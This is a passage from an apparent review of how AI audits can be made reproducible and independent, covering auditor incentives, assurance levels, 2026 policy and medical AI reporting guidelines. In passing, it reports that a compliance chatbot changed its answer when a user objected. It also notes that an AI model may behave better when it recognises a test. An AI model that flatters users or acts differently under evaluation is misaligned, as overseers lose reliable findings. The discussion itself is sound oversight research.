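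**Anchored scales** define each grade in words. Huang et al. and Siqueira de Cerqueira et al. both used them, but their assessors still differed, so anchored scales alone don't ensure agreement. They probably work best when they specify the evidence required for each grade. For vulnerability scanning, a grade of 1 might require a written policy, while a grade of 3 might require a scan that automatically blocks an unsafe release. This would have addressed the main disagreement over KServe and vLLM.

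In blind double scoring, two assessors judge the same evidence without seeing each other's findings. It is expensive, which may be why it is often only partial. Einarsson and colleagues had 449 answers reviewed, but only 82 by more than one person, because they prioritized covering more answers. Their reviewers agreed most on whether an answer's scope was appropriate (AC1 of 0.83) and least on the overall verdict of whether it was fit to publish (0.29). Before training, Kaiser's raters also agreed least on the overall rating. An assessment body that can double-score only part of its work should probably start with the overall verdicts.

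When two findings differ, someone has to adjudicate. Kaiser's raters discussed each case and called in two independent referees for three they could not resolve. Huang's assessors rechecked the files and kept the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous. That rule is sensible for security, but it favours caution and would make results harsher as the number of assessors grows. Adjudication also hides the earlier spread behind a single finding, much as consensus does in Z-Inspection. Huang and colleagues avoided this by publishing both assessors' original scores.

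**A protocol fixed in advance** prevents assessors from changing the rules once they have seen the results. It should at least specify the criteria, the acceptable evidence, the scoring rules and how to settle disagreements. Huang and colleagues put most of this into a versioned file so that a later assessor can apply the same rules. They also used a solver to prove that their program returns a result for every set of scores, and that stronger controls never make an attack look easier. The proof does not cover the scores that people enter, and the two assessors entered different ones in 40% of cases.

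Too rigid a protocol could stop assessors from following up on unexpected findings. For audits of the leading AI developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standardizing the process and report structure while letting auditors choose specific methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge. If auditors also recorded each departure from the protocol and the reason for it, a second team could repeat the work. The proposal has not yet shown whether this flexibility would reduce agreement between assessors.

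An **audit card** is a structured summary of how an assessment was done. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that it cover six things: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how their selection and payment might affect their integrity, and who reviewed the work. For each, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

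Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. If two of these reports conflicted, a reader often could not tell whether one team had more access. Audit cards would help explain such differences but would not by themselves reduce them. Agreement between assessors would be a useful addition to the cards' six features.

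The most demanding remedy is to have a second assessor repeat the work by drawing a new sample of records, interviewing different staff and running the stop procedure again. This tests both how the first assessor gathered the evidence and how they judged it, whereas rescoring their file tests only the judgement. Repeating everything would roughly double the cost, so it makes sense to repeat only the checks that could change the overall verdict, plus a few chosen at random.

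### AI systems as assessors

AI assessors can cheaply apply the same criteria to thousands of documents, but they are not always consistent. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools for finding out which of the Act's rules apply to a system. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. In another test, the same prompt produced a wrong answer with GPT-4o and a right one with GPT-5. An assessor should change a finding when the owner supplies new evidence or points out a factual error, but not merely because the owner is unhappy.

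Other results are more encouraging. Marino and colleagues gave their 120 excerpts to ten language models and compared each model's scores with the median of the three experts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a weighted kappa of 0.863 and was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, had a kappa of 0.624 and was too lenient, scoring above the median on 54% of excerpts and below it on 2%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. But a language model wrote the documents after being told which rules to break, and this may have made the violations easier for other models to find.

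High agreement can also mean very little. TERE4AI's AI judge matched the majority of experts on all 37 requirements for both correctness and completeness, but a judge that approved everything would have done the same. On clarity, approving everything would have matched the experts on 35 requirements, while the AI judge matched them on 31. The AI judge was more useful for finding doubtful cases. It marked seven requirements as not specific to the system, including all six that at least one expert had marked. But the instructions contained a similar worked example, so the judge and the experts may both have been following it.

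Using several AI judges seems an obvious improvement, but their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

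9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by several points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this finding to audits. The finding comes from short language puzzles, so the figure of two votes may not hold for judgements about human oversight or data protection. The underlying concern is still reasonable, especially when the assessor and the system under assessment use the same model. Suppose each misses 20% of a certain kind of fault. If their misses are independent, 4% of such faults will escape both, but if the misses have a correlation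 of 0.5, 12% will.

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that a person repeat the checks that the conclusions depend on, since a person shares none of the model's components. People and models may still find the same cases hard. AI assessors therefore seem most useful at present for screening large amounts of material and flagging items for a person, and less useful for confirming a finding as a second opinion.

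### Separating error from disagreement about values

According to Kaiser and colleagues, raters disagree either because one of them missed some information or because they interpreted the same information differently. For AI assessments, it helps to separate differences in interpretation that come from unclear criteria from those that come from differing values, because clearer wording can resolve only the first kind.

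| Cause | Example | What the report should record |
|---|---|---|
| Missed evidence | One assessor overlooks a file showing that security scans run | The corrected finding, both original findings and the evidence that settled the matter |
| Unclear criterion | Both see a scanning policy that nothing enforces, but only one gives credit for it | Both findings, the reading they adopted and a rule for future cases |
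| Different values | Both accept a triage tool's figures for missed emergencies and waiting times, but disagree on whether the trade-off is acceptable | Both findings, the reasons and the trade-off each assessor would accept |

Assessors can tell which cause applies by exchanging their evidence before discussing their conclusions. If one of them then changes a finding, the original finding was probably an error. If not, they can each write down what they think the criterion requires. This might have helped two of TERE4AI's experts. One gave a requirement a 2 for correctness because labelling it a "must" created "an obligation not stated" in the Act, while the other gave it a 5. They apparently disagreed about what the text meant, and a lawyer could probably have settled it.

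The report should show when assessors disagree about values. An average or median would hide the disagreement, just as the median of 1, 5 and 5 would suggest that the credit-scoring system was almost certainly compliant. But assessors could use "different values" to excuse careless work, so anyone who dissents should have to cite the evidence for their view. The body that set the criterion can then decide which trade-off it wants and state it in the next version.

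## Who chooses, pays and oversees the assessor, and what the assessor may see

Clearer criteria and better training help honest assessors agree, but they help much less if the assessors have a reason to be lenient. An assessor who hopes for another contract from a developer may read doubtful evidence more generously than one with nothing to gain. If every assessor in a market hopes for such contracts, they may agree closely on wrong findings.

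### How independence fails

A company can influence an assessment by choosing the assessor, paying the fee, limiting what the assessor sees and deciding what anyone may publish, even if it never asks for a particular result.

A company that can choose its own assessor has a reason to hire one known for lenient findings, and other assessors will notice who gets the work. Brundage and colleagues want a rule that payment can't depend on the result, but they acknowledge that this isn't enough, because the assessor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

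The pressure grows when one client provides much of the assessor's income. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI auditors might struggle to stay below such a limit. A firm that only audited six leading developers, for equal fees, would earn about 17% of its income from each. It would need at least seven such clients to get below 15%, and at least eleven to get below 10%.

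Even an assessor who takes no money from a company can depend on it for access. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and the developer could influence when they did the assessment, what it covered and what they published. Some developers did not name their evaluators. Because developers took part voluntarily, an evaluator who published an embarrassing finding risked losing access to the next model.

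An assessor may also be judging its own work, as when a firm helps to design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The example is fair, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do this work.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different arrangements produce more honest findings comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid an outside firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater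 and chimney gases, and reported the results to the plant and the regulator.

The system's rules included several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no team could audit more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the necessary measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

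The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
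- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, probably because the regulator was less likely to question them. Under the new system, the rate of false compliance was 23 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 80%.

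About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with most of the reductions at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think this happened because operators expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest audit.

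Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm still reported higher pollution where the plant had neither chosen nor paid it. This suggests that incentives were the main problem and that the auditors did not need to be replaced with more honest people.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. They also argue that the parts depended on one another. Without repeated readings, a plant could give even a well-paid auditor a little extra for a good report, and auditors could still win business by being known as lenient if they weren't randomly assigned.

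### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. An AI company that hires its own auditor creates much the same incentive as a Gujarati plant did, but we can't assume that AI assessors file false findings at a similar rate. It is more useful to ask whether the same remedy would work for AI.

Repeating the readings worked partly because a chimney emits a definite amount of sulphur dioxide, and both teams measured it with the same equipment. A second laboratory can repeat a technical test of an AI system in a similar way. But if a second assessor judges whether staff training is adequate, the result is only another opinion. Honest assessors often differ, as the two who scored the security of KServe and vLLM did. If their pay had depended on agreement, they would have lost money partly through bad luck, and each might have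 started guessing what the other would say. It would be safer to tie pay to matters with a clear answer, such as whether the assessor actually ran the tests described in the report. That check alone would probably have exposed some of the worst practice in Gujarat.

Another difficulty is that there are few AI audits, so random re-checks are less likely to catch a dishonest auditor. If an auditor files false reports on ten plants and each report has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that none is re-checked is 11% (0.8¹⁰). An AI auditor with two clients a year who files false reports on both would escape re-checks 64% of the time (0.8²). To reduce that to 11%, the overseer would have to re-check about two-thirds of the audits.

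Random assignment also needs a pool of suitable assessors. Over 30 firms took part in Gujarat each year, all doing the same kind of work. AI assessors are fewer and more specialised, and a random draw might send experts on biological weapons to examine a hiring tool. An overseer could draw at random only from the assessors qualified for each case. Random assignment might fit a sector like healthcare better than frontier AI, since many hospitals buy similar products and a health authority could run the pool.

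The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that punished plants, so in any sector, more honest AI audits may change little if nobody acts on them. Plants under both systems also knew the dates of the audit visits, which let them clean up for the day. An AI model could likewise behave better when it recognises a test, whoever pays the assessor.

### What the assessor may see

An honest assessor can still reach a wrong conclusion if the company shows it too little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The levels describe how much the auditor sees and how much it accepts on trust. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or sell testing services, which would probably gain from more demand for audits.

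| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, with some safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some inner workings of key systems, internal safety documents, samples of logs, and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
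| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, the training data, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits by several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

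In January 2026, the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the dates for them depended on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count the non-profit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits.

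The first two levels differ considerably. At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude after three weeks that it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It could easily have missed an ability that takes skill to bring out, or failed to notice that a safety procedure exists only on paper. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, asks staff how they make decisions in practice, and checks that the model it is examining is the one the public uses. It might then conclude that the company followed its own rules before a release, but it would probably still miss a model that the company had deliberately hidden.

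Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a finding that is true of one product can be misleading about the rest of the company. The public product may have good safeguards while staff use an internal version with fewer restrictions. Safeguards on the public interface are also little help if thieves can copy the model from a poorly protected server and run it without them.

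Stating the level in a report would show readers roughly how much access the auditor had. But Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary sketches, and two AAL-1 audits could involve quite different documents and amounts of time. So a report would still need the details of access that an audit card records, and a list of what the auditor accepted on trust. That list would also be useful for a hospital's triage tool, although most of the detail in the higher levels would not apply.

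The rules on independence also become stricter at each level. An AAL-1 auditor mainly has to disclose its conflicts of interest, whereas at AAL-3 someone other than the company must pay the auditor. This order seems partly backwards, because an AAL-1 auditor who relies mostly on the company's statements has at least as much room for leniency as one who can check everything. In Gujarat, payment by the plant badly distorted auditors' reports even though their visits were short and cheap. Separate payment would therefore be worth trying at AAL-1 too.

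### Who checks the assessors

Accreditation, in which an authority checks the assessment body itself, is the most established form of oversight. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certification bodies. It applies to bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certificate from such a body concerns how the organisation manages its AI, so it is not evidence that a particular triage tool used in a hospital gives safe advice.

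Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with several tiers and extra qualifications in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Accreditation should help to exclude incompetent auditors, but it would not remove the incentive to please a client, which the auditors in Gujarat had even though they were certified.

They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. It would inspect auditors' work, withdraw their accreditation if necessary, and fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor with equivalent access repeat it. Repeating audits in this way is the closest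 match to the re-checks in Gujarat, and would supply the evidence on reproducibility that studies of AI assessment mostly lack.

The results could go into a public clearinghouse. Brundage and colleagues suggest a live tracker that lists each company's safety policies, the regulations that apply to it, its lead auditor and the latest audit conclusions. If the tracker also kept old entries, readers could see whether a company had changed its auditor after an unfavourable report.

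*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes an economic case for independent certification. Buyers can't tell a trustworthy AI system from an untrustworthy one with similar marketing, so they discount everyone's claims and won't pay extra for safety. Disclosure by the developer doesn't solve this. An honest developer that publishes its system's weaknesses gives useful information to competitors and to people who might sue it, while a developer that says little avoids these risks. An independent certificate could let buyers recognise the better system and reward its developer.

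They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners as evidence of demand. In it, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and it measures what investors believe, not how such companies perform. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to depend on a system's effects in real use, which would make them more informative but slower to earn. A certifier that applicants choose and pay would also have the same conflict of interest as any other assessor in that position.

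### Cost, people, capture and secrecy

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The leading developers can afford this, but a start-up might abandon a product instead. The usual reply is to require the more expensive audits only where the risks are high, and to automate where possible. That seems reasonable for frontier AI, but even the lowest estimate would be out of proportion for many tools that hospitals and local agencies buy.

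The shortage of people may be harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred specialists work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing, so strict rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. Volunteers can fill some gaps, as they do in Z-Inspection, but are unlikely to sustain an audit lasting months. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers and letting specialists work as subcontractors under a lead auditor. Recent employees of a developer could also do narrow technical tasks if they do not lead the audit. These compromises are sensible, but each slightly reduces the audit team's independence or experience, so the audit report should disclose them.

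Fear of lawsuits could lead auditors to avoid the riskiest systems, where their work would be most valuable. A developer might sue over a report that hurt its share price, and it usually has far more money than the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They add that this protection must not create cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

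A body that oversees auditors can itself come under the influence of the AI industry, the audit industry or a government. Brundage and colleagues would therefore fund it from several sources, draw many of its board members from outside both industries, and involve more than one government in appointing them. They argue against having governments do the audits themselves, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and because concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution is risky. They do want governments to set the minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors.

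Developers also have legitimate secrets. An auditor who leaked a model could do great harm, and one who worked for several developers might carry ideas between them. Other industries use confidentiality agreements, monitored computers, or separate rooms where a small team may read documents but not remove them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that hid the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer, but only on small systems that were not in real use.

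Secrecy in the final report is a separate problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the company's board the full text and the public a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. This is better than letting the company write the summary alone. Another assessor couldn't repeat the work from the summary, but an oversight body with the full report could.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

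The most prominent policy is American and voluntary. In late September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the White House published these dates, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

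- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They are due a month before the standards, although an audit in the ISO/IEC sense needs requirements to measure against. They could use the month to prepare, or begin with the companies' existing policies. The controls are meant, among other things, "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

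The companies will hire the auditors themselves, so the accord does not adopt the main reform tested in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues had urged progress by the end of 2026 towards other payment models, such as payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. They did not recommend a particular model because there was too little evidence. Desai points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

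Much of the commentary comes from firms that sell related services. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Desai, Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), written for EY, one of the world's largest audit firms, recommends more active oversight by company boards. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), from the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, proposes a permanent role for third-party overseers. It discloses its authors' interest and leaves accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability for others to settle. These firms may well be right that the rules need more detail, but their recommendations would also tend to increase demand for their services.

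The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An independent auditor is of limited use if the law excludes most of the relevant systems or harms from the audit.

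The Center for Democracy and Technology counts recent state laws among American efforts to formalize outside assessment. The best-known state laws on frontier AI are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found few substantive safety standards in existing regulation, which generally required developers only to have some kind of safety policy. An auditor could check whether a company follows its policy but would have little legal basis for judging whether the policy is good enough. At the federal level, the U.S. House of Representatives' June 2026 discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* includes a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

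Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. The shortage of experts could therefore excuse a developer from the commitment.

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap sets out a plan to build an AI assurance profession. It starts with a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a skills framework and an account of the information assessors need from companies. It also announces an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The roadmap places no legal duty on companies, so it leaves them free to choose and pay their own assessors.

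## Assessment during design, development and acceptance

Even a fully independent assessor can examine only what exists, and that changes as a system develops. A hospital might want an AI tool that flags suspicious chest scans for radiologists to read first. Before the tool enters routine use, an assessor could examine it as a plan, a trained model, and an installed product that radiologists are learning to use.

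Medicine offers unusually good evidence on these stages because it has separate reporting guidelines for studies of models, studies of early clinical use, and trials. Each guideline lists the minimum information that a published study should include, and reviewers have counted how often studies include it.

### Design: is AI the right solution?

During design, the assessor can read the statement of purpose, the data collection plan and the list of expected risks. The assessor can also interview radiologists and patients, and check the hospital's records to see how long scans currently wait.

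The main question is whether the hospital should use AI for this problem at all. Vetter and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to leave that question open, so a tool could comply with the law and still be the wrong solution.

Suppose every scan now waits five days, and the tool would cut the wait to half a day for the 10% of scans it flags. If the radiologists still read the same number of scans a day, the average wait can't change, so the other 90% would wait five and a half days. If the tool flags 90% of cancers, the average wait for patients with cancer would fall from five days to one, but those whose cancers it misses would wait five and a half days instead of five. The assessor can compare these waits with those under simpler options, such as asking the referring doctors to mark urgent requests.

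A plan could easily overlook the patients whose cancers are missed. Vetter and colleagues suggest finding such groups by asking who wins and who loses, and whether the effects differ between the short and long term or between local people and the wider population.

The hospital should also define failure before any results can influence the definition. It might decide to abandon the tool if it fails to flag more than one in ten cancers, or if unflagged scans wait more than six days.

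A second assessor could recalculate the waiting times from the same records and check that the plan names the intended patients, the users and the limits. The two assessors might still disagree about whether faster diagnosis for most cancer patients justifies a longer wait for a few.

At this stage, the account of human oversight is sometimes too optimistic. St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that describing a product as mere support for clinicians can put it in a lower risk class. It may then receive less scrutiny from regulators and, under the medical software standard IEC 62304, less rigorous engineering. They give no figure for how often this happens. The plan for the chest tool might truthfully state that a radiologist reads every scan anyway, but this would not help a patient whose scan waits longer because the tool missed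 the cancer.

The development process may also lack a step for ethical questions. St John Lynch and colleagues proposed a model of the relevant ethical values and laws for the next edition of IEC 62304. The standards committee removed it from the draft for lack of consensus, since some members thought ethics was irrelevant to a software lifecycle. The committee still considered the model useful for a separate standard on ethics. A company that followed only the software standard might finish development before anyone asked whom the tool could disadvantage.

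### Development: data, a model and test results

By the end of development, the assessor can examine the training data, the model and the developer's test results. Before the assessment, the developer has to freeze a version by keeping an exact copy of the model and its settings, including the score above which it flags a scan, so that every assessor tests the same tool.

The guideline for studies at this stage is TRIPOD+AI. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 items for studies that develop or evaluate a model for estimating whether a patient has a condition or will develop one. (Studies of medical imaging and of diagnostic tests have further guidelines, called CLAIM and STARD-AI.) For the chest tool, researchers would have to report, among other things:

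- where and when they obtained the scans, and how well the scans represent the patients the tool is for
- who decided which scans showed cancer, if that took judgement, and what their qualifications were
- how the test data differ from the training data
- how well the tool performs, with confidence intervals, including in important subgroups
- how an outsider can run the model, and any restrictions on doing so

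An outside assessor needs much the same information. With access to the frozen model, the assessor can also test it on scans that the developer has never seen, and another laboratory can repeat that test closely. Rebuilding the model is much harder, because it requires a record of every choice the developer made and the original training data, which hospitals often can't share.

Subgroup results need particular care because the samples are often small. If the test data include only ten women under 50 with cancer and the tool flags nine of them, its detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%, so the assessor could not conclude that the tool works as well for younger women as for everyone else.

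Published studies often leave out information an assessor would need. According to *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, only 22.7% of the machine-learning studies met the TRIPOD+AI item on data sources, and none justified its sample size. Of the studies that the reviewers judged against the original TRIPOD checklist, 90.3% met the item on data sources. Part of that gap may come from the checklists, since the newer item also covers the reasons for choosing the data and how representative they are.

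*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of models for sepsis patients in intensive care. A measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk was available for 64 studies, but only 38 reported calibration. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of dying do die. Only three studies reported a prospective evaluation, which follows patients forward in time instead of using old records. Many of the 75 studies gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce the modelling.

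The weak points vary between fields. In *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of nine studies on breast cancer pathology reports, only one fully reported how it addressed fairness. The 28 studies in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* averaged 60% on the checklist, but only about 23% on the items about poor-quality data and what users have to do.

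Publishing a guideline may not change much at first. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* compares 214 abstracts on orthopaedic surgery from before TRIPOD+AI with 308 from the 18 months after it. None of the 522 met all four criteria the reviewers checked. The share of abstracts that gave both the number of participants and the number of outcome events rose from 32.7% to 39.9%, but this increase could easily be due to chance. Abstracts are short, though, and researchers had probably written many of the later papers before they could have read the guideline.

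Collins and colleagues stress that their checklist does not measure the quality of a study. A developer may have chosen its data well but failed to describe them. An assessor who has only the published paper can't tell whether undescribed data were chosen well, and should ask for the missing information before relying on the results.

### Acceptance: the whole system with its users

At acceptance, the hospital decides whether to put the tool into routine use. The assessor now examines the tool together with the scanners, the image archive, the software that sorts the reading list, and the radiologists.

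The case of the Epic Sepsis Model suggests that good results from development are not enough. Collins and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model". The hospital can check the tool with its own scanners and patients by running it silently, which means recording its flags without showing them to anyone and later comparing them with the diagnoses. At 200 scans a day, with one in 100 showing cancer, the hospital will need about 25 days to collect 50 cancers, plus time to confirm them.

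The assessor can then test the workflow by sending in scans with known findings and checking that the suspicious ones reach the top of the reading list. The assessor can also switch the tool off without warning, under safe conditions, to see how long the staff take to notice. If they don't notice, a real breakdown could leave urgent scans in the ordinary queue.

Another assessor can repeat these technical checks fairly exactly. The radiologists' behaviour is harder to repeat because they learn from experience, and after a month their trust in the tool may have risen or fallen. The same staff would therefore behave somewhat differently in a second assessment. Records of when and how often radiologists agreed with the tool would help to explain a different result.

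Vetter and colleagues suggest including trustworthiness in the acceptance test if the user has specified it as a requirement. A hospital should therefore write trustworthiness checks into the purchase contract, since the supplier may refuse to fix a problem that the contract doesn't cover.

Two more medical guidelines apply once clinicians start using a tool. DECIDE-AI, from May 2022, is for small, early studies in real care. CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials, and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* describes the 14 items that it adds to the general CONSORT checklist. Researchers have to report more about people and the workplace as a tool gets closer to routine use:

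| | TRIPOD+AI: the model | DECIDE-AI: early clinical use | CONSORT-AI: trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | The full model or a way to run it | The version, and any changes during the study | The version, and whether others can access the tool or its code |
| Input data | Sources, dates and representativeness | How staff obtain and enter the data, and what happens to poor data | Which data are eligible, and what happens to poor data |
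| Users | Whether they must handle the data, and the expertise they need | How researchers recruited and trained them, and how they learned to use the tool | The expertise they need, and how the output affected decisions |
| Results | Performance, including in subgroups | Errors, harm, and how often users departed from the tool's advice | Trial outcomes, harm and an analysis of the tool's errors |

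Studies of early clinical use seem to report AI-specific evidence poorly. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well*, checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma against DECIDE-AI. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the generic items, such as objectives and conflicts of interest, but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones.

Nine of these studies came out before DECIDE-AI, so their researchers could not have followed it. But they scored almost the same on the AI-specific items as the nine published after May 2022 (an average of 8.2 points against 8.4, out of 28). Researchers had probably submitted some of the later ones before the guideline existed, and none of the 19 cited it. Some also look more like model studies than early clinical use, including one that compares machine-learning methods on eye scans. Many DECIDE-AI items would be hard to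 apply to such a study, so the 30.3% may overstate the problem.

Trials are reported better overall. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the full CONSORT-AI checklist. But only 20% of trials met the item on algorithm version, 31% the item on access to the full protocol, and 42% the item on access to the tool or its code. A hospital that reads an excellent trial of the chest tool may therefore be unable to tell whether the trial tested the version on sale.

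The trials that cited CONSORT-AI met a median of 96% of the items, compared with 84% for those that cited no guideline. Careful researchers may be more likely both to use a guideline and to report well, so the guideline may not explain the whole difference. Only three of the 52 journals required or recommended CONSORT-AI.

Newer trials have similar gaps. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 74 trial reports, nearly all of which tested large language models. Only 23% fully reported the version of the AI system, and 42% fully reported the access arrangements. The item on how researchers handled poor-quality input applied to 72 reports, and none fully reported it, whereas 63% of the trials in Martindale and colleagues' review met that item.

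The reviewers' scoring rules may explain much of that last difference. Ko and colleagues split the item into eight questions and counted it as reported only if a paper answered all of them, while Martindale and colleagues counted "not applicable" as meeting an item. Ko's two reviewers agreed well (kappa 0.81), but a team using a different rule could get a very different percentage from the same papers.

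Some of the omissions seem to begin before the trial starts. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* covers 19 published trials and 21 trial protocols. Both the trial reports and the protocols often lacked information on input data, performance errors and access to the tool. An assessor could ask for these details when reviewing the protocol, while the researchers can still arrange to collect them.

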